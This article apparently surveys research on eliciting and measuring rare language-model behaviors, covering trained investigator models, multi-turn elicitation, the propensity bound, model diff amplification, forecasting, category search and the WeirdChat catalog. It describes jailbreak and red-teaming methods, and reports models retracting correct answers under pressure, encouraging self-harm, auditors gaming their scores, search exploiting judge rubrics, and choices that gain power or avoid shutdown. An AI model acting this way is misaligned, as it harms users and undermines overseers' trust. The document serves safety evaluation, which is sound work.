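The investigator can be much smaller than its target. In another test on exact strings, an investigator with one billion parameters did as well as one with eight billion (100% against 99%), but it did worse on more open-ended requests (84% against 100%). Li and colleagues ran every experiment on one machine with eight graphics processors, a modest setup for this kind of research.

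The method also works on behavior that developers have tried to prevent. Within 25 tries per request, it got Llama-3.1 8B to give harmful replies to all 50 requests in a standard test set, according to a grader that sometimes gives false positives.

### From strings to rubrics

A developer is more likely to ask whether a model ever endorses a certain false belief, in any words, than whether it produces an exact string. Li and colleagues handle this with two models. The first reads a rubric for the behavior and writes a response that would satisfy it. The second, trained as before, reads that response and writes a prompt to elicit it.

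The response-writing model also learns from reversed data. Li and colleagues collected ordinary responses from the target, had GPT-4o-mini write a question about each, and had a judge model answer the question. They then trained the response-writing model to produce the response from the question and answer. DPO and the Frank–Wolfe rounds follow, except that the reward is now the probability that the judge gives the wanted answer after reading the response.

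In early experiments, Li and colleagues tried a single-stage version, in which the investigator wrote prompts directly from the rubric and the judge scored the target's replies. On rubrics made from ordinary conversations, this scored −1.13, no better than supervised training alone. The two-stage version scored −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 scored by the prompts that originally produced the responses.

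Li and colleagues didn't test why the single stage failed, but a likely reason is that its feedback barely distinguishes one failed prompt from another. Suppose the investigator is trying to get the target to claim that matadors wave red capes because the color angers bulls. If every prompt it tries leads to a correct answer, the judge rates all the replies about equally low, so the training pairs hardly show which prompt came closer. When the goal is a full response, the target's token probabilities show which prompt made the false sentence slightly more likely, even if the target wouldn't yet write it.

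The split also has two drawbacks. The second model is trained to elicit one response, so a prompt that draws out the same false belief in different words gets a lower reward than it should. And if the first model writes something the target would never say, the second model cannot succeed. Having the first model propose several responses reduces both problems.

### Misconceptions and symptoms

The main rubric experiments targeted the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. One set of rubrics came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Li and colleagues turned the benchmark's incorrect answers into 3,600 rubrics, each used to check whether a response supports a specific false answer. For the other set, GPT-4o extracted 3,804 descriptions of behavior from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, such as having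 intrusive thoughts and trying to suppress them through repetitive actions. Li and colleagues chose this source because chatbots sometimes appear to have unhealthy personality traits, as when Microsoft's Sydney chatbot declared an attachment to a journalist in 2023.

A behavior counted as elicited if at least one of 25 prompts produced it, in the opinion of a judge model.

| Investigator | Misconceptions elicited | Behaviors from the manual elicited |
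|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| Round 2 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Round 3 | 84.4% | 80.9% |
| All rounds combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement came from supervised training. The later stages added 3.5 percentage points for misconceptions and 5.2 for the manual's behaviors, of which the Frank–Wolfe rounds contributed only 1.5 and 0.1. These rounds may have added so little partly because the penalty weight was 0.1 here instead of 0.5. In the toy example, a weight of 0.1 was too small to make the investigator switch, and the published examples for the manual are consistent with this. For a behavior related to hoarding, the investigators from the first two rounds both asked the target to rewrite a text from the perspective of someone who can't let go of things, and the third used a close variant.

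When Li and colleagues pooled 25 prompts from each of the three rounds, the share of misconceptions elicited rose to 93%. They take this as a sign that different strategies suit different misconceptions. That may be partly right, but 75 prompts would elicit more misconceptions than 25 even if they all came from one investigator, and Li and colleagues don't report how the pooled prompts compare with 75 from a single investigator.

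The examples also show how broadly the rubrics define success. To elicit the belief about matadors, the investigator asked how matadors provoke bulls, and the target answered that the cape's movement and color stimulate the bull's instinct to chase, which could misinform a reader. For the belief that a vampire's bite turns its victim into a vampire, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued the story. The continuation supports the false claim, as the rubric requires, but most readers would call it fiction rather than a hallucination. Likewise, a model that writes as a hoarder when asked to is following an instruction. The 81% therefore shows that Llama can portray most of the manual's behaviors, but not that it tends to have them.

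### What 25 tries show about frequency

The best of 25 tries is a generous measure. If each prompt for a behavior has the same independent chance q of working, then

chance of at least one success in 25 = 1 − (1 − q)²⁵

With q at only 7.3%, this comes to 85%. The same 85% would result if every prompt worked for 85% of the misconceptions and none worked for the rest. A developer would view these two cases very differently, but couldn't tell from Li and colleagues' figure which one held.

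If every misconception had the same 7.3% chance (q) of being elicited on each try, 75 tries would elicit 99.7% of them. The pooled figure was 93%, so some misconceptions must be much harder to elicit than others, even with prompts from three investigators.

A run of 25 failures does not prove that a behavior is absent. An investigator whose prompts work 11% of the time would still fail 25 times in a row in about one search out of 20. An investigator may also miss a prompt that another would find, so whether a search succeeds depends on the investigator as well as the target.

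The success rate is further still from the frequency in ordinary use, which is

sum over all prompts x of (share of users' prompts that are x) × (probability of the behavior after x)

Training an investigator replaces users' prompts with prompts chosen to make the behavior more likely. The investigator could therefore elicit a behavior 100% of the time even if no user would ever see it.

To estimate how often a behavior will occur in use, a developer has to start from prompts like those users write. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to do this when the behavior is too rare to show up in testing. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behavior, and finds that the largest probabilities observed grow predictably with the number of queries. Extending this trend gave usable forecasts for up to a thousand times as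 many queries as the test contained. An investigator's prompts can't replace the test queries, because they were selected for their high elicitation probabilities. But an investigator complements the forecast by showing that a behavior is possible and what it looks like. Transluce's later propensity bound connects that kind of search to more ordinary prompts.

### Conversations with several turns

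Li and colleagues' investigator sends one message and stops. Some failures need a history. A model can contradict its own correct answer only after it has given one, and can forget a user's dietary restriction only after the user has mentioned it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, studied such cases at Google DeepMind and compared three classes of method by how each uses the target model:

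- Methods based on prior knowledge never query the target. They include fixed benchmarks and test messages written by a language model that has only a description of the behavior.
- Offline methods learn from the target's responses to an existing collection of prompts. Li and colleagues' supervised stage belongs here.
- Online methods learn from the target's responses to the investigator's own messages, as DPO does in Li and colleagues' later stages.

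Huang and colleagues' own online method, EMBER, uses reinforcement learning. The investigator writes 32 candidate messages for the same point in a conversation, the target answers each one, and training favors the candidates with above-average rewards. In the multi-turn version, the investigator and the target alternate, and the reward depends on the whole exchange. In the first attempts, the investigator wrote the same message at every turn, so they added a penalty for repeated wording. They also had the investigator state a general strategy before writing each message.

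The researchers tested three target behaviors. The first is wrongly admitting to a mistake after a user disputes a correct answer, tested in 73 conversations from an existing benchmark. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open and stood by the answer when the investigator objected. After a second, angrier objection naming another player, it apologized and invented a score for that player's victory. The second behavior is ignoring a preference that the user mentioned earlier, tested in 20 conversations. The third is writing one of 574 harmful strings.

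The averages below are calculated from Huang and colleagues' results on five open target models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of generated test cases that worked, without a best-of-25 selection, so this measure is stricter than Li and colleagues'.

| Method | Retracts a correct answer | Ignores a preference | Writes harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
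| Untrained model with a description of the behavior | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline training | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one turn | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two turns | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% for online methods. These averages use the better version of EMBER for each target, so two of them are slightly higher than any single row.

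Online training clearly did best on retracted answers and harmful text. On ignored preferences, the fixed benchmark had a higher average than EMBER, although Huang and colleagues write that such tests find few or no failures. The benchmark's conversations found failures in the three smaller models 35% to 40% of the time, more often than EMBER did, but in the two larger models only 5% of the time. EMBER's two-turn version found failures in those two models 13% and 16% of the time. With 20 conversations, 5% is a single failure, so none of these numbers is precise.

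The evidence that fixed tests become less effective over time is stronger for retracted answers. The benchmark, from February 2024, still made Mistral's model retract correct answers in 21% of conversations, but it never made Llama-3.1 8B do so. EMBER made that same Llama model retract correct answers about half the time. A developer relying on the benchmark would have concluded that the problem was gone, when Llama had only stopped retracting answers in response to the benchmark's mild phrasings, such as asking whether it was sure.

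EMBER needed a few thousand queries to the target for each behavior. The offline method used 140,000 conversations per target but can reuse them for any number of behaviors. Over 100 behaviors, that would be 1,400 queries each, fewer than EMBER needs. Amortization is meant to produce this saving, but so far it comes with much lower success rates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Li and colleagues because it includes only their supervised stage, not the DPO that follows.

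Adding turns didn't reliably help. On harmful text, the two-turn version succeeded less than half as often as the one-turn version. In a separate test with one to three turns, both the success rate and the number of successes per query fell as turns were added. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it is hard to tell which message led to a success, and because the investigator initially tends to make direct requests rather than build up to them. Two turns did find failures that one turn couldn't, such as the Djokovic case, where the target gave in only after the second objection.

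The investigator's instructions affected its success more than its size did. Against Mistral's model, naming the behavior in the instructions raised the investigator's success at eliciting retracted answers from under 10% to 40%, and having it state a strategy first raised this to almost 80%. Adding examples of strategies didn't help. Doubling the investigator from four to eight billion parameters slightly lowered the average success rate across three targets, from 51.9% to 49.2%. Huang and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' step-by-step reasoning to keep replies short, so the rates may not hold for those models when they reason first.

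EMBER has the weakness that the Frank–Wolfe rounds are meant to fix. Against a given target, its one-turn investigator settled on a single type of message for retracted answers. This has some value, because a pattern that works across many questions is a systematic failure. Training on just one conversation gave an average success rate of 30% on the full set. But a developer learns only one way to produce the failure. Huang and colleagues found more ways by training separate investigators on different conversations, though some of the resulting patterns rarely worked on other conversations.

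All these investigators are told what to look for, but Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor to discover a hidden behavior without being told what it is. The auditor, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to a target whose standing instructions contain the behavior. Scoring each investigation separately led the auditor to game the score, so they had a judge compare two investigations of the same target instead. Half of the training cases had no hidden behavior, which taught the auditor not to raise false alarms. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The best auditor varied one detail of a situation at a time and compared the target's responses, as in a controlled experiment, and seldom pressed the target to confess.

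## Finding rare behaviors behind ordinary prompts

Suppose that after a certain prompt, a model shows some behavior in 1% of its responses. A researcher who samples 100 responses has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model shows the behavior in only one response out of 10,000, the chance is 1%. The calculation is the same as for an investigator's 25 tries:

chance of at least one case in n responses = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

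where p is the probability of the behavior in each response. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 behavior, the researcher would need about 30,000 responses. A popular chatbot writes far more than that. If the behavior occurred at this rate across a billion responses, there would be about 100,000 cases.

Rare behaviors also stall reinforcement learning. EMBER's investigator tries 32 messages at a time. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of working, all 32 would fail in 99.7% of batches and get the same reward, so the investigator would learn nothing about which message was better. The reward would rarely reflect even a tenfold improvement, because all 32 messages would still fail in 97% of batches.

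Li and colleagues' two-stage method avoids this problem by rewarding prompts that make one specific response more likely. But that reward doesn't measure how often the target shows the behavior overall, in whatever form it takes.

### The propensity bound

*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (Transluce, 2025) introduced the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often a target model shows a behavior. The method samples responses from a second model that shows the behavior more readily, then corrects for how much less probable those responses are under the target.

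To derive it, let p_m(y | x) be the probability that the target writes response y after prompt x, and let s(x, y) be a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how fully the response shows the behavior. The quantity of interest is the target's average score:

P(x) = sum over all responses y of p_m(y | x) × s(x, y)

If the judge gives only zeros and ones, P(x) is the frequency of the behavior in responses to the prompt x. If the judge also gives scores in between, P(x) also reflects how strongly the responses show the behavior.

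Sampling from the target is a poor way to estimate P(x) when almost every sample scores near zero. The researcher therefore samples from a proposal distribution q(y | x), which could be the target with an added instruction to show the behavior. Multiplying and dividing each term by q gives

P(x) = average over responses y from q of [s(x, y) × p_m(y | x) / q(y | x)]

This is importance sampling, which is exact as long as q can produce every response that scores above zero. If q is 1,000 times as likely as the target to produce a response, that response gets a weight of one thousandth.

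The average can be very noisy, because a few responses with large weights may dominate it. Taking logarithms makes it steadier. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log P(x) ≥ average over responses y from q of [log s(x, y) + log p_m(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the lower bound. The expression in brackets needs only one sampled response, so it can serve as the reward for a prompt.

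*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) trains an investigator with the PRBO and explains why this reward is more informative. The reward can rise before the target has ever shown the behavior, because high-scoring responses from q become more probable under the target as the prompts improve. Once the prompts begin to work, the target's ordinary responses become informative too, so the method also samples some of those.

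To illustrate the bound and the smoother reward, suppose that only two responses show the behavior, and each gets a score of 1. After a certain prompt, the target writes response A 8 times in 100,000 and response B 2 times, so the behavior's true frequency is 10 in 100,000. The bound depends on how often q writes each response.

| Share of response A under q | Share of response B under q | Lower bound on the frequency |
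|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 in 100,000 (exact) |
| 50% | 50% | 8 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 4.4 in 100,000 |

Suppose a better prompt makes both responses ten times as probable under the target and leaves q unchanged. Every sampled reward rises by log 10, or about 2.3, so a single sample for each response is enough to detect the improvement. If the researcher instead drew 100 direct samples per prompt, they would see no cases 99% of the time with the old prompt and 90% with the new one.

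### When the bound is loose

The gap between log P(x) and the bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the distribution proportional to p_m(y | x) × s(x, y). When every score is zero or one, that distribution is the target's distribution over responses, restricted to those that show the behavior. The bound is then exact only if q produces those responses in the same proportions as the target, as in the first row of the table.

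In practice q may fall far short of this. If the target has 50 equally likely ways of showing a behavior and q uses only one of them, the bound is at most a fiftieth of the true frequency. Small differences in wording also compound over long responses. Suppose the target always shows the behavior after some prompt, but q phrases it slightly differently, so that the tokens q generates are typically 5% more probable under q than under the target. Over 200 tokens, the ratio grows to 1.05²⁰⁰, and the bound is only about 1 in 17,000.

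Scores of zero are also a problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one failed response from q would make the whole average useless. To avoid this, either failed responses must score slightly above zero or q must show the behavior every time.

A low bound is therefore no evidence that a behavior is rare. A high bound does show that the behavior is common after that prompt, if the judge is right and the average includes enough samples. Averaging is necessary because a single sampled value can exceed log P(x) by chance.

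Transluce used the PRBO to train investigators to write realistic prompts for the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the summary in *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, the investigators found previously unknown behaviors, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. These findings are more worrying than a model playing a hoarder on request, because the user hadn't asked for the behavior.

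### Amplifying what training changed

The PRBO requires a description of the behavior, but a developer who has just trained a model may not know what to describe, because training can have unexpected side effects. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method that makes such side effects more visible by comparing the model before and after training and exaggerating the difference.

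Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Goodfire's method replaces these scores with

amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after training − logits before training)

where α is a positive number that sets the strength. It samples a token from the amplified logits, adds the token to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. In terms of probabilities, each token's new weight is

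p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

before rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. If training doubled a token's probability and α is 0.3, amplification raises its weight by another 23%. This is a small change for one token, but over 20 such tokens it would multiply the weight of the whole passage by 64. A response that training made slightly more probable at many points can therefore become much more common.

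Goodfire tested this on three small models.

| Model and behavior | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run: complying with a request for a hurtful remark | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model trained to repeat a hateful phrase after a trigger word: the phrase without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

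The medical example is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on other subjects. Researchers usually study this with data that is entirely bad, but Goodfire mixed in a small share of bad advice because real training data is more likely to look like that. Across mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when the share of bad advice was small.

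The OLMo example shows how a developer could get an early warning. Before the reinforcement-learning run, the model refused the request in all 50,000 samples, and by the end it complied in 1 out of 100. After 5% of the run, amplification already showed signs of the change, while ordinary sampling did not. Amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size, since the amplified rate of 1 in 25 was four times the finished model's rate.

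Goodfire says the method is for detecting behaviors and would overestimate their frequency. Users won't interact with the amplified model, which may write things that the trained model almost never would. An amplification strength (α) of 20 worked for OLMo because the two versions hardly differed after 5% of the run, but Goodfire recommends a smaller value later in training, when the differences are larger. Too high a value makes the text incoherent.

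A language model judged which answers were harmful, and some of its judgments are debatable. In the medical experiment, for example, the unrelated question came from someone who was fed up with their husband, and the judge labeled one answer harmful that suggested building a friendship with him before leaving. A developer would need to read the amplified answers and then look for the same behavior in ordinary samples. The method also requires logits from the model before and after training, which outsiders can get only when a company publishes both sets of weights.

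*BLOOM-WILT*, an auditing method from 2026, changes the target's sampling in a related way. It compares the target's ordinary token probabilities with its probabilities when instructed to show a named behavior. It favors tokens that are plausible under both and excludes any that are too improbable without the instruction. Across eight behaviors and four small models, it scored higher than the auditing tool it extends in 30 of 32 settings. One of the behaviors, mentioning goblins for no reason, was a harmless quirk that ChatGPT once acquired in training. Asked why food browns when cooked, Llama-3.2 3B compared the chemistry to the social life of a goblin tribe. Developers can study such examples and train against them, but the paper acknowledges that its scenarios are sometimes contrived and may not reflect behavior with real users.

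### Forecasting the worst query

Before a release, a developer may want to know what ordinary sampling would turn up at a much larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates this from each query's elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response, then

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the chance that at least one response shows the behavior. The formula at the start of the section is the special case where all the probabilities are equal. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, would give an aggregate risk of 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

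Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the worst of them. The method therefore extrapolates from the highest probabilities it has seen. It first converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. For many kinds of random quantity, extreme-value theory predicts that the highest values follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

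log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

As a result, each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the largest probability shrinks by a constant factor. The numbers below are made up to show how a forecast works. The first two rows represent a developer's test measurements, and the rest continue the pattern by multiplying the negative logarithm by 0.75 each time.

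| Number of queries | −log₁₀ of the largest probability | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3.00 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for harmful information for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers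 of ten.

The direction of the errors also matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line through the ten highest scores underestimated the largest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A separate experiment tested choices a model might make without a malicious user. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power or help it avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. The paper notes that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

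Measuring an elicitation probability takes little compute when the behavior is an exact string, because it can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in one pass. For a behavior that could take many forms, the researchers had to sample 100 to 500 responses to every query and count how many showed it. In a smaller test with such behaviors, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the largest probability would exceed 50%.

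All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. In the main experiment, that source was a model prompted to request dangerous information, so the results forecast what would happen after many such attempts, not in ordinary use. A developer could use a sample of real conversations instead, but the forecast would still fail if people began to use the model differently. The paper contrasts this weakness with those of optimized search, which can find behaviors too rare to occur in practice or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

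### Searching for kinds of query

An optimized prompt may work only in its exact wording, which users may never type. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of both Transluce's PRBO work and Li and colleagues' work in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. They instead search for categories of query, described in plain words, in which the target often misbehaves. For example, the category "The query is in English. The query asks about dogs" covers countless possible messages.

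Rahn and colleagues began with 1.4 million queries from public datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed ten attributes of each query, such as its subject, tone or format. From these lists, they trained a category generator, which writes realistic combinations of attributes, and a query generator, which writes realistic queries that fit a given category. They also trained a separate reward model for each of 12 principles that an assistant should follow, from a document Anthropic had published for its Claude models. The reward r(x, y) increases with how severely response y to query x violates the principle.

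To score a category c, the query generator writes 16 queries, the target answers each one, and the scores are averaged:

R(c) = [r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(x₁₆, y₁₆)] / 16

One of their two search methods, category-level reinforcement learning (CRL), trains the category generator to propose categories with higher scores. It doesn't train the query generator, so the queries stay natural. The reward for a category was the highest of its 16 scores instead of their average, and this produced categories with higher average scores.

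The other method, query-category iteration (QCI), requires no training. It keeps the five queries that have drawn the worst responses so far and prompts Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify what they have in common, which becomes the current category. QCI then tries new queries from versions of this category with some attributes removed, along with queries from random categories, and updates the five worst. Removing attributes helps show which ones matter. Because this kind of search settles quickly on one area, Rahn and colleagues ran 15 in parallel and kept the best category.

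They compared both methods with random sampling from the category generator and allowed each search 102,400 queries to the target. The table gives the average score of the best category for two of the four models compared. Scores are comparable only within the same principle.

| Target and type of violation | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, advocating AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
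| Llama-3.1 8B, supporting illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, advocating AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, supporting illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both methods beat random sampling in every comparison. CRL did better than QCI in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and principle, but QCI was ahead on religious discrimination for all four models and found good categories with fewer queries.

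The scores don't show what share of the responses a person would object to. The searches also optimize against the reward model, which may overrate some responses. The main comparison allowed queries that openly ask for bad behavior, so it doesn't measure how efficiently the searches find failures with innocent queries. To find those failures, Rahn and colleagues used a filter model that gave open requests for bad behavior the lowest possible reward, and they report what the filtered searches found.

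Some of the findings are still surprising. When users asked Llama-3.1 8B to predict the future of technology, it often answered that AI would rule humanity. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a request for funny names for women's courses with sexist stereotypes, and in an essay about the Spring Festival, it described a childhood in China as its own. The attributes can also interact. Rahn and colleagues report that questions about future technology were far more likely to lead to talk of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for a list. They suspect that models pick up accidental associations because their training combines many separate datasets.

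A category is useful for estimating how often a failure will occur because it separates two factors:

expected violations = number of queries × share of queries in the category × violation rate in the category

If a category makes up one in 100,000 queries and 30% of its responses violate a principle, a million queries would produce about three violations from that category. The search is designed to find categories with a high violation rate, but measuring a category's share of queries requires data from real traffic.

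That share could be very small, because some of the categories are narrow. In one category that led Claude Opus 4.1 to suggest serious crimes, the queries had to ask about business ideas in the grey market for cars and specify exactly ten items, short descriptions, a list format and a minimalist style. If five such conditions were independent and each held for 10% of queries, all five would hold for one query in 100,000. A developer could test whether the violations persist when some conditions are dropped, as QCI does during its search. If the violations persist, the failure affects far more users than those whose queries meet every condition.

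### WeirdChat

Most of the searches described so far produced only a handful of published examples. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a public catalog of over 1,300 behavior patterns and more than 175,000 annotated transcripts. It covers six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and two versions of Qwen3.6. Companies often build products on such models, and those products may have the same failures.

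The team searched for harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behavior, models' false claims about their own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. Every entry begins with a single user message, so the catalog doesn't cover failures that develop over a conversation.

The team searched for the messages in two ways. A white-box search, with access to the model's internals, evolves prompts step by step toward a behavior. A black-box search generates and tests many prompts using only the model's responses. It could in principle work on commercial models too, but by the arithmetic at the start of this section, it needs a great many responses when a behavior is rare.

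Gemma 4 31B judged whether each response showed the behavior, using detailed rubrics that the team had revised after checking transcripts by hand. Gemma 4 31B is also one of the six models in the catalog, so for its own entries it judged responses from another copy of itself. A judge with the same blind spots as the target could miss some of the target's failures.

After collecting the successful transcripts, the team grouped similar prompts into patterns. It then sampled many new responses from the target to estimate how often each pattern produces the behavior. The rates range from 1% to nearly 100% of responses. A language model compared the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they were, and the team used these comparisons to give each pattern an Elo score, the kind of rating used to rank chess players.

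In one of the stranger entries, a user writes to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in English about an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless someone is thrown overboard. The message has labeled sections for the scenario and the task, and it asks for a utilitarian analysis and a comparison with virtue ethics. The model's answer is sensible but entirely in Russian, even though the message doesn't mention Russian or Russia.

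Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why this happens, but the catalog includes the exact prompt, so other researchers can try to find out. They could remove the labeled sections, replace the lifeboat with another dilemma, or translate the question into French, and count how often the model still answers in Russian. If only the labels mattered, the behavior would have little to do with ethics.

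Other patterns range from harmless to dangerous. Some models invent a name for the user, deny being an AI or claim to have a physical body. Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who had asked how to clean kitchen tiles. Nemotron 3 Ultra encouraged self-harm when a user wanted a ritual to mark a friendship, and one of the Qwen models encouraged suicide in a user who described being a financial burden on relatives. None of these users had asked for such responses, although the friendship request did ask for something "visceral" and the last user was plainly vulnerable. These prompts are ordinary in the sense that a real person could have written them, but they may not be common.

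### Why the catalog can't show how often users meet a behavior

Sampling new responses was important because a search keeps the prompts that worked, and some worked by luck. If a search tries 10,000 prompts that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a behavior, about ten will succeed on the first attempt. In new samples, those ten prompts will still produce the behavior only about 0.1% of the time. Without this check, the catalog could list them as reliable ways to produce the behavior.

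The new samples correct for luck in the responses but not for the choice of prompts. Like an investigator's success rate, a rate in WeirdChat leaves out how often people send such messages. A pattern's rate and its frequency in use can therefore differ greatly, as in this made-up comparison:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate after a matching prompt | 1% | 100% |
| Share of users' messages that match | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
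| Cases per million messages | 10 | 0.1 |

Ranked by the rate, pattern B is 100 times worse. Users would meet pattern A 100 times as often.

The rates for rarer behaviors may also be imprecise. The catalog averages about 135 transcripts per pattern. If a rate were based on 135 responses and only one showed the behavior, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below 0.1% to about 4%.

One model could have more entries than another only because the team searched it longer or because these search methods found its failures more easily. The number of patterns about false claims also depends on how hard the team looked for false claims. The same caution applies to other searches. Anthropic (2026) describes its simulations of misbehaving AI agents as a record of what turned up when researchers actively looked for serious misalignment.

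Estimating how often a behavior occurs requires data collected without looking for that behavior, such as the coding agent sessions Zhang had. Simulated users are a compromise when they resemble real ones. For its mental health evaluation, Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to the companies' chatbots.

A company could also combine its own logs with WeirdChat to estimate how often a behavior occurs in use. It could describe a pattern's prompts as a category, have a judge model count matching messages in a random sample of the logs, and multiply their share by the rate at which the model misbehaves on those prompts. For very unusual prompts, this gives only an upper limit. If a million randomly chosen messages contain no match, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million match. Even if the model misbehaved on every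 match, that would be at most about 3,000 cases per billion messages.

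## Checking that a discovery is real, and what the searches miss

The accuracy of an estimate of how often a behavior occurs depends on the judge model that decides which responses show it. Researchers will report a behavior that isn't there if the judge is too lenient, and miss a real one if the judge is too strict or they search in the wrong places. False findings are easier to check than missed behaviors because researchers can always read the responses the judge flagged.

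### How a search exploits gaps in a rubric

When Chowdhury and colleagues built WeirdChat, their first judge for self-harm counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation. Under that rubric, the judge could flag first-aid advice for a sprained ankle as encouragement of self-harm.

The gap might hardly affect a test on ordinary conversations, but it matters more in a search, which keeps only the responses that the judge flags. As with the judges that read ChatGPT conversations, a judge's flags become less reliable as the behavior becomes rarer. If a model encourages self-harm in one response out of 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, about 99% of the apparent discoveries will be false. This fits what Chowdhury and colleagues observed, that searches exploit gaps especially when a behavior is difficult to elicit.

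A search that learns from the judge makes the problem worse. If advice about icing a sprain gets the same reward as a dangerous reply and is much easier to elicit, training will steer the search toward questions about sprains. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

Each WeirdChat rubric is a series of yes-or-no questions that lead the judge to a verdict. Chowdhury and colleagues repaired the rubrics in rounds:

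1. An automated search looked for responses that met a draft rubric.
2. A person read the transcripts it found and labeled whether each one really showed the behavior.
3. Where the judge disagreed with the person, a language model revised the rubric to match the person's labels.
4. The team repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the person's.

Searching again in each round is useful because a revised rubric can have new gaps, which the search is good at finding. But the loop is better at removing false alarms than at finding misses, because the person reads what the search finds, and it looks for examples that the draft rubric scores highly. If the draft overlooks indirect encouragement, the person may never see an example of it.

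Sampling new responses, as Chowdhury and colleagues later did, would not have caught the judge's mistake about ice. The model would have kept recommending ice, the judge would have kept flagging it, and the catalog would have listed harmless advice as a dangerous behavior that the model reliably repeats.

### When one model has several roles

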